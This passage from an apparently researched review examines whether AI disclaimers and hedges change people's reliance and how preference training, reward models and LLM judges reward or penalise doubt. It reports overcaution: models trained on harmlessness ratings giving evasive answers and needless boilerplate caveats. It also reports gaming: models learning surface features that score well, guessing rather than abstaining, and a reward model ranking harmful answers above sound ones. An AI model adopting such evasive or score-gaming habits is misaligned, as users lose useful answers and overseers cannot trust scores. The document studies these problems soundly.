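| 301-word passage about AI (second experiment) | lower | no significant change (p = .07) |
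| Correction (second experiment) | no significant change | lower (p = .008) |
| 301-word passage and correction (second experiment) | lower | lower (p < .001) |

The long passages made people more sceptical of AI in general, but the article they had just read influenced them about as much as before. The short disclaimer didn't detectably change even their general trust.

This result is in one respect better evidence than the medical trial, which only failed to find an effect. Spearing and colleagues calculated that their data were 5.8 times as likely if the short disclaimer had no effect on people's views as if it had some effect, which is moderate evidence that it had none.

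The article clearly shifted opinion, and did so about equally whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a fictional human author, Alex Kennedy. The disclaimer did not detectably reduce that influence, and here too the reason can't be that there was little reliance left to reduce.

The evidence on the longer passage is less clear. In the second experiment it came close to reducing the article's influence, and the same calculation favoured "no effect" by only 1.4 to 1, which is hardly evidence. The researchers also could not detect a difference between the passage and the correction when they compared the two directly. It is therefore fair to say that people grew sceptical but believed the article anyway in the first experiment, but that conclusion is shaky for the second.

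Spearing and colleagues suspect that readers who distrusted AI still didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. The last row of the table fits this explanation. The passage and the correction together reduced the article's influence more than the correction alone (p = .047), and left readers' views statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. General distrust seems to have helped once readers learned what to distrust. If the same holds for chatbots, a general disclaimer might help alongside a specific correction even if it does nothing alone, but nobody in the experiment saw the short disclaimer and the correction together.

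The setting differs from ordinary chatbot use in two ways. First, the researchers had asked for a misleading article, whereas most false answers are unrequested and appear among true ones. Second, the study measured how much readers agreed, on a scale from 0 to 10, with statements about tax policy, on which people disagree for many reasons. Blanchard and colleagues class this agreement as reliance, but none of the readers had to act on anything.

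### Second opinions on medical advice

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a survey that is closer to the case of the sore back. In August 2025, 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven of the answers included a disclaimer. For each answer, participants said whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion.

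The disclaimers had mixed effects. Among the seven answers with a disclaimer, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89%. Several answers without one were close to the top of that range, including an answer on chest pain and one on a rash, both at about 88%.

The survey can't really separate the effect of the disclaimers from the effect of the advice they came with. The researchers judged five of the 15 answers to be wrong, and only one of those five had a disclaimer. The other six disclaimers came with sound advice. So when people looked for a second opinion on an answer without a disclaimer, they were often reacting to bad advice.

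The only wrong answer with a disclaimer told someone with worsening heartburn to ignore it, because "Heartburn is never dangerous", and then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. After reading it, 89% of participants would have sought a second opinion, the highest share among the seven answers. But 77% also disagreed that the advice was accurate, which is reason enough to ask someone else even without a disclaimer.

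The disclaimers also varied. Some were general statements that an AI cannot diagnose, and others were referrals to a healthcare provider. Everyone saw the answers in the same order, so people may have grown warier or more tired as they went along. Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge these limits and call the work exploratory. The results show no sign of a large, dependable benefit from disclaimers, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

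### Whether warnings make a system look honest

The claim that caution can make matters worse goes back at least to OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 system card*, which describes the risks of a model that newer ones have since replaced. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 still tended to hedge, and that some of its early studies suggested this hedging "may inadvertently foster overreliance" because users come to trust the model's caution. It gave no numbers or reference for those studies. It also warned that users might pay less attention to hedges over time.

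In the same passage, OpenAI listed hedging language among its existing protections against overreliance. But a hedge could reduce reliance on the answer it appears in while increasing reliance on answers without a hedge. Someone who has seen a chatbot express doubt about one drug may conclude that it does so whenever it is unsure, and then accept the next answer without checking because it contains no doubt. This would be dangerous because, as OpenAI pointed out, GPT-4 didn't reliably admit its limitations.

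The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues partly tests whether hedges create false security. If they do, people who see hedges on some answers should do worse when a wrong answer has none. Compared with people who never saw a hedge, the group that saw first-person hedges did better on those questions, and the group that saw impersonal hedges did about the same. But each participant saw only eight answers, and trust in a system's caution might take weeks to develop.

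This mechanism also requires caveats that appear on some answers and not others. A general disclaimer appears under every answer, so its absence can't reassure anyone. A fixed warning could raise trust only by making the whole system seem more honest.

*The Transparency Trap* proposes that a disclaimer can increase people's confidence in an AI, and calls this the "transparency paradox". Its evidence is remarks that participants wrote after rating short texts. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and that this increased their confidence. Such remarks show that some people read a disclaimer this way, but not how many do, or whether they then follow more advice.

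The ratings in the same study are weak evidence. Participants rated how strongly "the disclaimer" had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. Texts with no disclaimer averaged 3.12, and texts with bold disclaimers averaged 3.40, the highest of any format. If people give a middling score to a warning that wasn't there, the scale is measuring something other than the influence of warnings, and small differences on it mean very little.

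In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, published in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2026, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight posts about food and health that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated known rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red label at the top with the words "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated how reliable each post was from 1 to 5.

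The label lowered the rating of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised the rating of false ones, apparently by about 0.7 points based on the reported coefficients. It was meant to encourage scrutiny, but it made true and false information harder to tell apart.

That result is worrying for anyone who designs such labels, but it isn't evidence that admitting weakness makes a system look honest. The label identifies the source of the text without warning that the text may be wrong. An impression of honesty should also have helped the true posts, but they lost credibility. Lin and Zhang suggest that the label raised the ratings of false posts because people think of machines as objective, and lowered those of true posts because people also think of machines as cold and poor at explaining. They propose adding a second label, warning that nobody has verified the information, and leave it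 to future studies to test.

The choice of posts allows a more mundane explanation. In a preliminary test, the researchers kept only the accurate posts that people rated above 3.5 and the false ones rated between 1.5 and 2.5. A label that merely made readers less sure of their judgment would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale, and the result would look much the same. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

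The more direct tests don't show warnings raising trust. The short disclaimer in Spearing's first experiment produced no significant change in trust, although the evidence for "no effect" was weak (1.6 to 1). Hedges in Kim's experiment hardly changed how trustworthy people found the system, and first-person hedges made them less willing to use it. Among the medical students, those who saw the warning switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis 0.6 percentage points more often, a difference well within chance. The interval is wide enough that a warning could increase reliance, but no experiment here has found that it does.

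### Few records of what people do

Of the studies introduced in this section, only the trial with medical students recorded a decision, and the patients were fictional. The others recorded agreement, intentions or ratings of credibility. These are poor substitutes for decisions, because people's stated willingness to rely on an AI is only a rough guide to how often they follow it. People who say in a survey that they would seek a second opinion don't face the pain, waiting lists or pharmacy closing times that can affect a real decision.

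Experiments also tend to show people the warning without the advertising. Blanchard and colleagues note that an organisation that posts a disclaimer usually promotes the same system too, and that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat its answers as checked. A disclaimer that has some effect in a survey without advertising might therefore have less effect on a company's website.

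Blanchard and colleagues cite court cases as evidence from outside the laboratory. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI-generated falsehoods. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources, and judges in several countries have penalised them for citing authorities that don't exist. Blanchard and colleagues take the steady flow of cases as a sign that general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional or laborious. The cases do show that people who know about the risk, as most lawyers surely do by now, don't always check. But the database contains only failures. It leaves out lawyers who read a warning, looked up a citation and deleted it, so we can't tell from it how often warnings work.

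## The view that models hedge because hedging scores well

If routine caveats do as little for users as the trial with medical students suggests, something else must explain why models write so many of them. One explanation is that, in the comparisons developers train on, preferred answers contain more hedges than rejected ones. This can be true even if the hedges don't help readers or please raters. Whatever the reason for the difference, a reward model fitted to those choices can reward the hedges themselves, and training will then produce hedges where they serve no purpose.

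### How a hedge earns points it doesn't deserve

Suppose raters care only about whether an answer is right. They compare 1,000 pairs, each with a right answer and a wrong one, and pick the right one 80% of the time. The right answers tend to come from careful writers, who also hedge more, so 60% of the right answers contain a hedge, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. If whether one answer in a pair is hedged is independent of whether the other is, 520 pairs contain exactly one hedged answer.

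| | Pairs | Hedged answer wins | Unhedged answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right answer has a hedge | 360 | 288 | 72 |
| Only the wrong answer has a hedge | 160 | 32 | 128 |
| Total | 520 | 320 | 200 |

A reward model that could detect hedges but not check facts would have only the bottom row to go on. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit is

$$r_{\text{hedged}} - r_{\text{unhedged}} = \ln\frac{320}{200} \approx 0.47$$

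The hedge gets 0.47 points, although no rater gave it any credit. With the illustrative β of 0.1 from the earlier example, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of hedging by about 110. A model that began by hedging 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones would end up hedging about 99% of both. Its hedges originally marked answers that were more likely to be right, the opposite of what readers would expect, but after training they would be ritual caveats that tell readers almost nothing about whether an answer is right.

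This happens because the reward model can't check the facts. Raters chose the right answer 80% of the time whichever answer had the hedge (288 of 360 in the first row and 128 of 160 in the second), so a reward model that could recognise right answers would give the hedge no credit. Real reward models can recognise some right answers but not all, so hedges should get the most undeserved credit on questions where answers are hard to check.

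Reward models can favour any surface feature of an answer, regardless of how helpful the answer is. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, exclamation marks and bold text as examples.

### Early suspicions

When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it admitted that the model was too wordy and kept restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. It blamed trainers' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive, as well as over-optimization, in which training keeps raising a reward model's score after real quality has stopped improving. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) attributed ChatGPT's hedging and self-doubt to over-optimization. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists hedging and the phrase "As an AI language model…" among its typical signs in early chat models. These are informed diagnoses of old models, but they come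 without measurements, and Lambert calls it an open question which errors in training cause such failures.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, explains how preference data can come to favour evasive answers. The company had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two answers. Because "I can't answer that" is harmless, the workers probably tended to choose evasive answers, and the reward models trained on their choices probably rewarded evasion. Anthropic then had a language model judge harmlessness against written principles, and the resulting models were almost never evasive. When trained too long, however, they could add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts. Neither stock response is strictly a caveat, but in both cases a habit that scored well spread to answers where it did nothing useful.

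### Training on a judge's preferences

The clearest measurements come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023 that answers questions about pictures. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) trained it on pairs of answers from a pool of 12 models, using ratings by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model also from 2023, to decide which answer in each pair was better. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model, and relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula.

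The answers that GPT-4V preferred contained more hedges. In pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 15%, Liang and colleagues counted 2,664 hedges in the preferred answers and 1,794 in the rejected ones, a ratio of 1.48. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed less, at 60.6% of preferred answers and 55.5% of rejected ones.

They then compared LLaVA's answers before and after training on three sets of test questions.

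| | AMBER | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hedges | 1,413 → 3,075 | 441 → 1,046 | 20 → 142 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 79% → 98% | 77% → 100% | 11% → 55% |

Over the three sets together, "appears to" became 2.1 times as frequent and "seems to" 4.1 times.

Under the formula, even a five-point gap in the training data could cause changes of this size. If hedging in one answer of a pair were independent of hedging in the other, shares of 60.6% and 55.5% would give a hedged answer a score advantage of about 0.21. With a β of 0.1, that advantage would multiply the odds of hedging by about eight, raising a share of 79% to 97% and a share of 11% to 50%. The close match with the results is partly luck, since this β is only illustrative.

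The table gives raw counts, not rates per word, so longer answers would also raise them. But length can't easily explain why "possibly" appeared only 1.2 times as often while "seems to" appeared four times as often. The phrases that grew more weren't always the ones the judge favored more. "Appears to" was 1.85 times as common in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones, compared with 1.43 times for "indicates", yet LLaVA's use of "indicates" grew 3.7 times and its use of "appears to" only 2.1 times. LLaVA seems to have learned a generally cautious style, not the particular phrases that scored best.

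### A reward model that became more sensitive to hedges

Puri and Prakash (2026) came across a similar effect in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, which studied whether a reward model that learns to prefer harmful advice in one field will also prefer it in others. As a harmless comparison, they trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labeled as preferred. The politer answers happened to contain 37% more hedge words (6.05 per answer against 4.43).

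Puri and Prakash then had the reward model score 799 new pairs of answers. Before the politeness training, the gap between the two scores in a pair was almost unrelated to which answer had more hedges (a rank correlation of 0.07). After the training, the correlation was 0.26. That is still weak, accounting for only about 7% of the variation in rank, but the correlation rose even though the training labels were for politeness.

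The reward model may have picked up something other than hedging. The politer answers were also 29% longer, and in 41% of pairs only the politer answer had an exclamation mark. Most of the extra hedges came with the extra length, since the politer answers had 4.4 hedges per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the others had 4.1. In the one politeness pair that Puri and Prakash print, the rejected answer is clearly more hedged. The experiment shows that a reward model can become sensitive to hedges as a by-product, but not how much of this sensitivity the hedges themselves caused.

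More worryingly, the politeness training also made the reward model score some harmful answers above sound ones. Each of the 799 pairs contained one harmful answer and one sound one. The model had never scored the harmful answer higher before the training, but afterwards it did so in 9.5% of pairs. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedges may be the reason, because the harmful answers in this set contained more of them (3.40 against 2.63 on average). In another set of 800 pairs, where the harmful answers contained fewer hedges than the sound ones, the model scored the harmful answer higher in only 0.1% of pairs. This fits their suggestion, but the two sets also contained different kinds of questions. The harmful answers in the first set were more reassuring too, which might have been enough to raise their scores from a reward model trained on politeness.

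### A liking for vague answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models and LLM judges favour length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness more than people do. To isolate each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that the side effects of machine rewriting would largely cancel out.

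One of their examples compares two answers about the benefits of exercise. The specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

Four reward models, three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and three people per pair chose between the versions. The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the vagueness pairs. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time.

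For vagueness, the human judgments came from three of the paper's own authors, because most of the questions were about language-processing research and needed expert readers. They weren't neutral raters, since they had picked this subject because they thought preferring vague answers to scientific questions would be a clear flaw. But they agreed with one another about 86% of the time.

Vagueness is also different from hedging. "Exercise supports health" is vague but expresses no doubt, while "I'm not sure whether three days of ibuprofen is safe for you" expresses doubt about something specific. The experiment is therefore evidence about vagueness, a related habit, rather than about hedging itself.

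In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data where only one answer had jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, people preferred the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time, but the reward models preferred it 47.5% of the time. People may have chosen many of the jargon-heavy answers in the training data for other reasons, and the reward models seem to have learned to reward the jargon itself. The hypothesis predicts the same pattern for hedges.

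Preferences in the training data explain vagueness less well. The paper singles out lists and jargon, but not vagueness, as features that people had favoured in those data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest instead that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false.

The researchers added 1,000 pairs in which the rejected answer was a deliberately vague rewrite, then retrained the reward models. The models' preference for vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points and their disagreement with people by about 23, while their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

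### Rewarding the hedge or the accuracy

Hedged answers might also win because they contain fewer false statements. The judge would then be rewarding accuracy, and hedged answers would score well as a side effect.

LLaVA's results give this idea some support, because its accuracy improved as its hedging rose. On Object HalBench, the share of answers that mentioned an object missing from the picture fell from 52.7% to 43.7%. That test doesn't use an LLM judge, so hedging couldn't have improved the score by appealing to one. GPT-4V's preferences evidently contained information about accuracy.

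But rewarding accuracy doesn't require rewarding hedges. Liang and colleagues also labelled the pairs with a score of their own, which measures how much of an answer's content the picture supports. Under this score, preferred and rejected answers contained almost the same number of hedges (a ratio of 1.02). Training on these labels cut the share of answers with a missing object to 18.7%. (The resulting model also mentioned fewer of the objects that really were in the AMBER pictures, though Liang and colleagues found that it kept its advantage when they matched models for coverage.)

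A model can also avoid false statements by saying less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a model to describe images using an LLM judge that gave each description a single overall score. False claims fell quickly, but the descriptions became shorter and left out more facts. The paper treats hedging as another common way of gaming the score, and its own reward deducts points when phrases such as "might be" exceed a small allowance. If hedges arise this way, they can raise the score even if the judge gives no credit for hedging itself. The judge penalises errors, and when there is no dog in the image, "there might be a dog" is a smaller error than "there is a dog".

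This route may matter less with human raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors had relatively little effect on people's overall scores, so avoiding them would raise a model's score less.

Liang and colleagues tried to test directly whether judges favor hedged answers. They edited 96 of LLaVA's answers by fixed rules, such as changing "there is" to "there appears to be", without adding any claims about the picture. All three judges gave the edited answers higher scores on average.

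| Judge | Original answers | Edited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 |

The increases are statistically significant, and these judges are far newer than GPT-4V, so the problem isn't limited to older models. However, the edits also added an opening phrase, "Based on the visual information in the image", and a filler sentence at the end. Any of the three changes could have raised the scores.

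Even if the hedges raised the scores, the judges may have been right to reward them. The judges flagged between 56% and 64% of the original answers as containing something false, so many of the hedges were added to answers that deserved doubt. Some developers explicitly ask judges to reward warranted doubt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instructs an AI judge to assess whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, and to treat doubt about the exact point in question as better than general doubt.

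To distinguish between the possible explanations, a cleaner experiment would use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with three versions of each: one unchanged, one with a hedge, and one with a neutral sentence as long as the hedge. The neutral sentence would show how much of any gain in score was due to length.

| What the judge rewards | Hedge on a right answer | Hedge on a wrong answer |
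|---|---|---|
| Hedging as such | score rises | score rises |
| Well-placed doubt | score falls | score rises |
| Fewer false statements | no change | little change, unless the hedge makes the claim less false |

Researchers could then test what the hedges contribute in training by adapting a method that *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses for other surface features. The method leaves the preferred answer alone, inserts one feature into the rejected answer while keeping its content, and retrains the reward model on these pairs. Researchers would insert hedges, then train a language model against the corrected reward model. If that model hedged less and didn't make more errors, the extra hedges had been increasing the reward without improving accuracy.

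None of these studies had people rate otherwise identical answers with and without a boilerplate disclaimer or a referral, and "there appears to be a dog" is very different from "please ask your doctor". The closest human evidence is Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, where randomly placed first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. But those participants were users who each saw one version of an answer, rather than raters choosing between two. The case that hedging scores well is therefore much stronger for LLM judges than for people, who tend to disfavor uncertain language in recorded preferences, according to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024).

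## The view that raters and reward models punish doubt

The person with the sore back who asks whether the tablets are safe will find "I'm not sure" disappointing, and raters may too. Some researchers therefore read the preference data as evidence that raters penalise doubt rather than reward it, so that training removes hedges and leaves models sounding surer than they should. DeVilling (2025) makes the boldest version of this argument in *The Polite Liar*, claiming that training on raters' choices produces text indifferent to truth, which is how the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit. The essay offers no data of its own. The available data show that people mildly dislike doubt and that reward models penalise it much more strongly.

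### A mild dislike in people

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain".

| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Expressions of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

The differences are statistically significant but small. In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text, and 8% less often than text that stressed its certainty. They also chose the emphatic text 9% less often than plain text, so they had a bias against doubt but none in favour of certainty. (The three figures don't fit together well. If hedged text loses to emphatic text and emphatic text loses to plain text, hedged text should lose to plain text by more than 9%.)

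Rejected texts were about 12% more likely than chosen ones to contain a hedge. In the pairs that Liang and colleagues analysed, GPT-4V leaned the other way by a similar amount: the answers it preferred were 9% more likely to contain one. Neither analysis held the rest of the text constant. Perhaps models hedge when they are stuck, and raters rejected those answers because they were worse anyway. (Kim's participants, who saw otherwise identical answers, were also less willing to use a system that hedged in the first person.)

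### From a small bias to a large one

Zhou and colleagues then had a reward model score replies to questions about capital cities. OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained the model on these four collections. Plain replies averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 points means that a plain reply beats a hedged one 99.7% of the time. The raters were nowhere near that lopsided. If "9% less often" means that plain text won about 54.5 of every 100 comparisons, a reward model that matched the raters would have a gap of only

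$$\ln\frac{54.5}{45.5} \approx 0.18$$

With the illustrative β of 0.1, even that small gap would reduce the share of answers a model hedges from 50% to 14% at the optimum.

The size of the larger gap is hard to interpret, though. According to the paper, the replies were only openings such as "I think it's", and there is no particular reason to expect a reward model trained on whole answers to score fragments sensibly.

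Models did change in the direction these scores would push them. Zhou and colleagues asked several models from 2023 and earlier to answer exam questions and say how certain they were. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2, which had only learned to predict text, used more hedges than expressions of certainty. The versions trained on preferences did the reverse. An intermediate version of GPT-3, trained on example answers but not on preferences, still favoured hedges. This suggests that preference training caused the change, although the versions may have differed in other ways.

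Removing hedges can do harm, because people treat a plain answer as a confident one. In one of the paper's experiments, 25 people saw a question and only the first words of an AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

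### Newer reward models are harsher

OpenAssistant's reward model is weak by current standards. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, and OpenAssistant's did no better than chance at telling right from wrong solutions to school maths problems. It was also the most tolerant of hedges of the five.

Fein and colleagues took questions with known answers in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and compared answers that began "The answer is" with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". By their standard, a good reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. It would therefore penalise doubt about a right answer, but never enough to rank that answer below a wrong one.

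In practice, hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Same, after correction | Accuracy on a general test, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 | 69.8% → 69.9% |
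| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 | 85.4% → 86.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 | 79.8% → 79.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 | 89.4% → 89.3% |

Skywork-Llama-8B was the most accurate of the five on the general test and penalized hedges the second most. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, it scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 46% of the time, which is below chance. When both versions were wrong, it scored the unhedged one higher about 98% of the time.

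The correction in the table requires no retraining. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and calculates the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers, did the same for the plain versions, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction, *p*, that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that component from every answer before the model calculated its score:

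$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The correction nearly eliminated the penalty with little effect on general accuracy. It also made Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for hedged answers depend partly on whether the model could identify the right answer, which is more useful than ignoring hedges altogether. Before the correction, the model almost always preferred the plain version of a right MMLU answer, whether or not it could identify that answer as right. Afterwards, it preferred the plain version 65% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 34% of the time when it couldn't.

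At 65%, the corrected model would still reward a needless hedge on about a third of the right answers it could recognise, so a language model trained on it might add needless hedges instead of omitting needed ones. Fein and colleagues didn't test this by training a language model on the corrected scores. Their questions also all had checkable answers, unlike much of what people ask chatbots.

### Confidence as a number

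A hedge changes the style of an answer as well as its confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this problem by using confidence scores instead. They attached a random score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to copies of answers from a standard test of reward models. The reward models consistently rated the high-score copy of an answer above the low-score copy, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores.

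Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they trained the reward model further on such copies, so that it learned to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

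Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the bare answer, $\bar{r}$ is the running average and *s* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8.

Both repairs worked fairly well on small models. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama3-8B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 17.3 points after ordinary preference training. The first repair reduced this gap to 12.1 points and the second to 4.6. Accuracy stayed at 76 or 77% throughout.

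The paper's experiments clearly show that reward models score confident answers higher, but they give weaker support to its other claim, that ordinary preference training makes calibration worse. When Llama3-8B answered without reasoning first, ordinary training reduced the calibration error on four of the six tests. Accuracy had risen on those four, so high confidence had become more justified.

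Fein and colleagues also tried their own correction on stated confidence, using the labels "low", "medium" and "high". In one reward model, it doubled the correlation between the label the model favoured and whether the model had picked the right answer, but in two others it more than halved that correlation. Removing half as much of the signal avoided the loss, so those two models' preference for confidence evidently contained some information about which answers were right.

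### Judges with the answer in front of them

LLM judges can penalise hedges even when they are given the right answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Some candidates included a hedge that didn't change their content. The table shows how often each judge accepted 844 GPT-4 answers that people had marked as correct.

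| Judge | Plain answers accepted | Hedged answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4-turbo was the exception, and the larger Llama model lost far less than the smaller one. Some hedges were also so strong that they sounded like refusals. A strict marker might reasonably hesitate over an answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but".

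In a sample of 100 answers, human markers were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. This is weak evidence about the raters who produce preference data, because the markers had a reference answer and most raters don't. Raters who can't check an answer have more reason to be swayed by how sure it sounds.

The same paper shows that such a bias could reverse the result of a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to its answers but not the other model's, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

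These results seem to contradict Liang and colleagues, whose judges scored image descriptions higher after edits that included added hedges. Those judges were about two years newer, which may fully explain the difference. The tasks also differ. A hedge can soften a false claim about a picture, but a question about a capital city has one short answer, and hedging a wrong answer doesn't make it more correct. Neither study gave both tasks to the same judges.

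### When guessing pays

A model can score lower for expressing doubt even if nobody dislikes doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero. Guessing is therefore the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

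Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It knows 60 of the answers and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40.

| Marks for a wrong answer | Expected score if it guesses all 40 | Score if it abstains on all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 60 |
| −1 | 60 + 10 − 30 = 40 | 60 |
| −3 | 60 + 10 − 90 = −20 | 60 |

The model that gives 30 wrong answers scores higher under the usual marking than the one that gives none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, which uses a language model to grade on a scale, might still give "I don't know" a lower score than an answer containing a false statement.

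They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3. (The paper lists 2 for the second, which is a slip.)

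This argument explains why models fail to abstain better than it explains why they fail to hedge. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" still earns full marks from a program that checks for "Canberra", so exam-style marking gives a model no reason to drop the hedge unless the marker penalizes hedges, as GPT-4o seems to. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging as another way to signal uncertainty, but they analyze only the choice between answering and abstaining.

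Their argument also concerns test scores, which influence training only to the extent that developers try to raise them. Right-or-wrong marks affect training more directly when developers use them as the reward, as they often do for maths. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changed that reward so that "I don't know" earned some credit. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This supports the argument that the marking scheme partly causes the guessing.

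### Doubting the answer or warning about the system

The two readings of the preference data may describe different kinds of caveat. A rater who wanted a yes or a no would find the ibuprofen answer less useful if it said "I'm not sure whether three days in a row is short enough", but "Please ask your doctor or pharmacist" leaves the answer intact and may even look responsible. If raters and reward models respond this way, training would remove the hedge and keep the referral. Answers would then sound sure of every claim and end with a reminder to check them all, as many chatbot answers do.

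The experiments on reward models support the first half of this idea, since they all tested doubt about a particular answer. The results from Liang's judges fit less well, because the answers GPT-4V preferred contained more phrases like "There appears to be a dog", which also express doubt about a particular claim. Perhaps such phrases are mild enough to soften a claim without seeming to admit ignorance. That would also fit the finding by Bharadwaj and colleagues that reward models favour vague answers more than people do.

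No study has tested the distinction directly. The closest is *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models in late 2023. Each person saw up to four answers to the same prompt and scored them from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues counted certain kinds of phrase and estimated how the ratings varied with each, controlling for length, the model and other features.

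Cautious language, including "consult a" and "not a substitute", made almost no difference. An increase of one standard deviation went with 0.05 more points, with a standard error of 0.16. The same increase in refusals and disclaimers went with 2.14 fewer points. (For comparison, greater length went with 5.56 more.)

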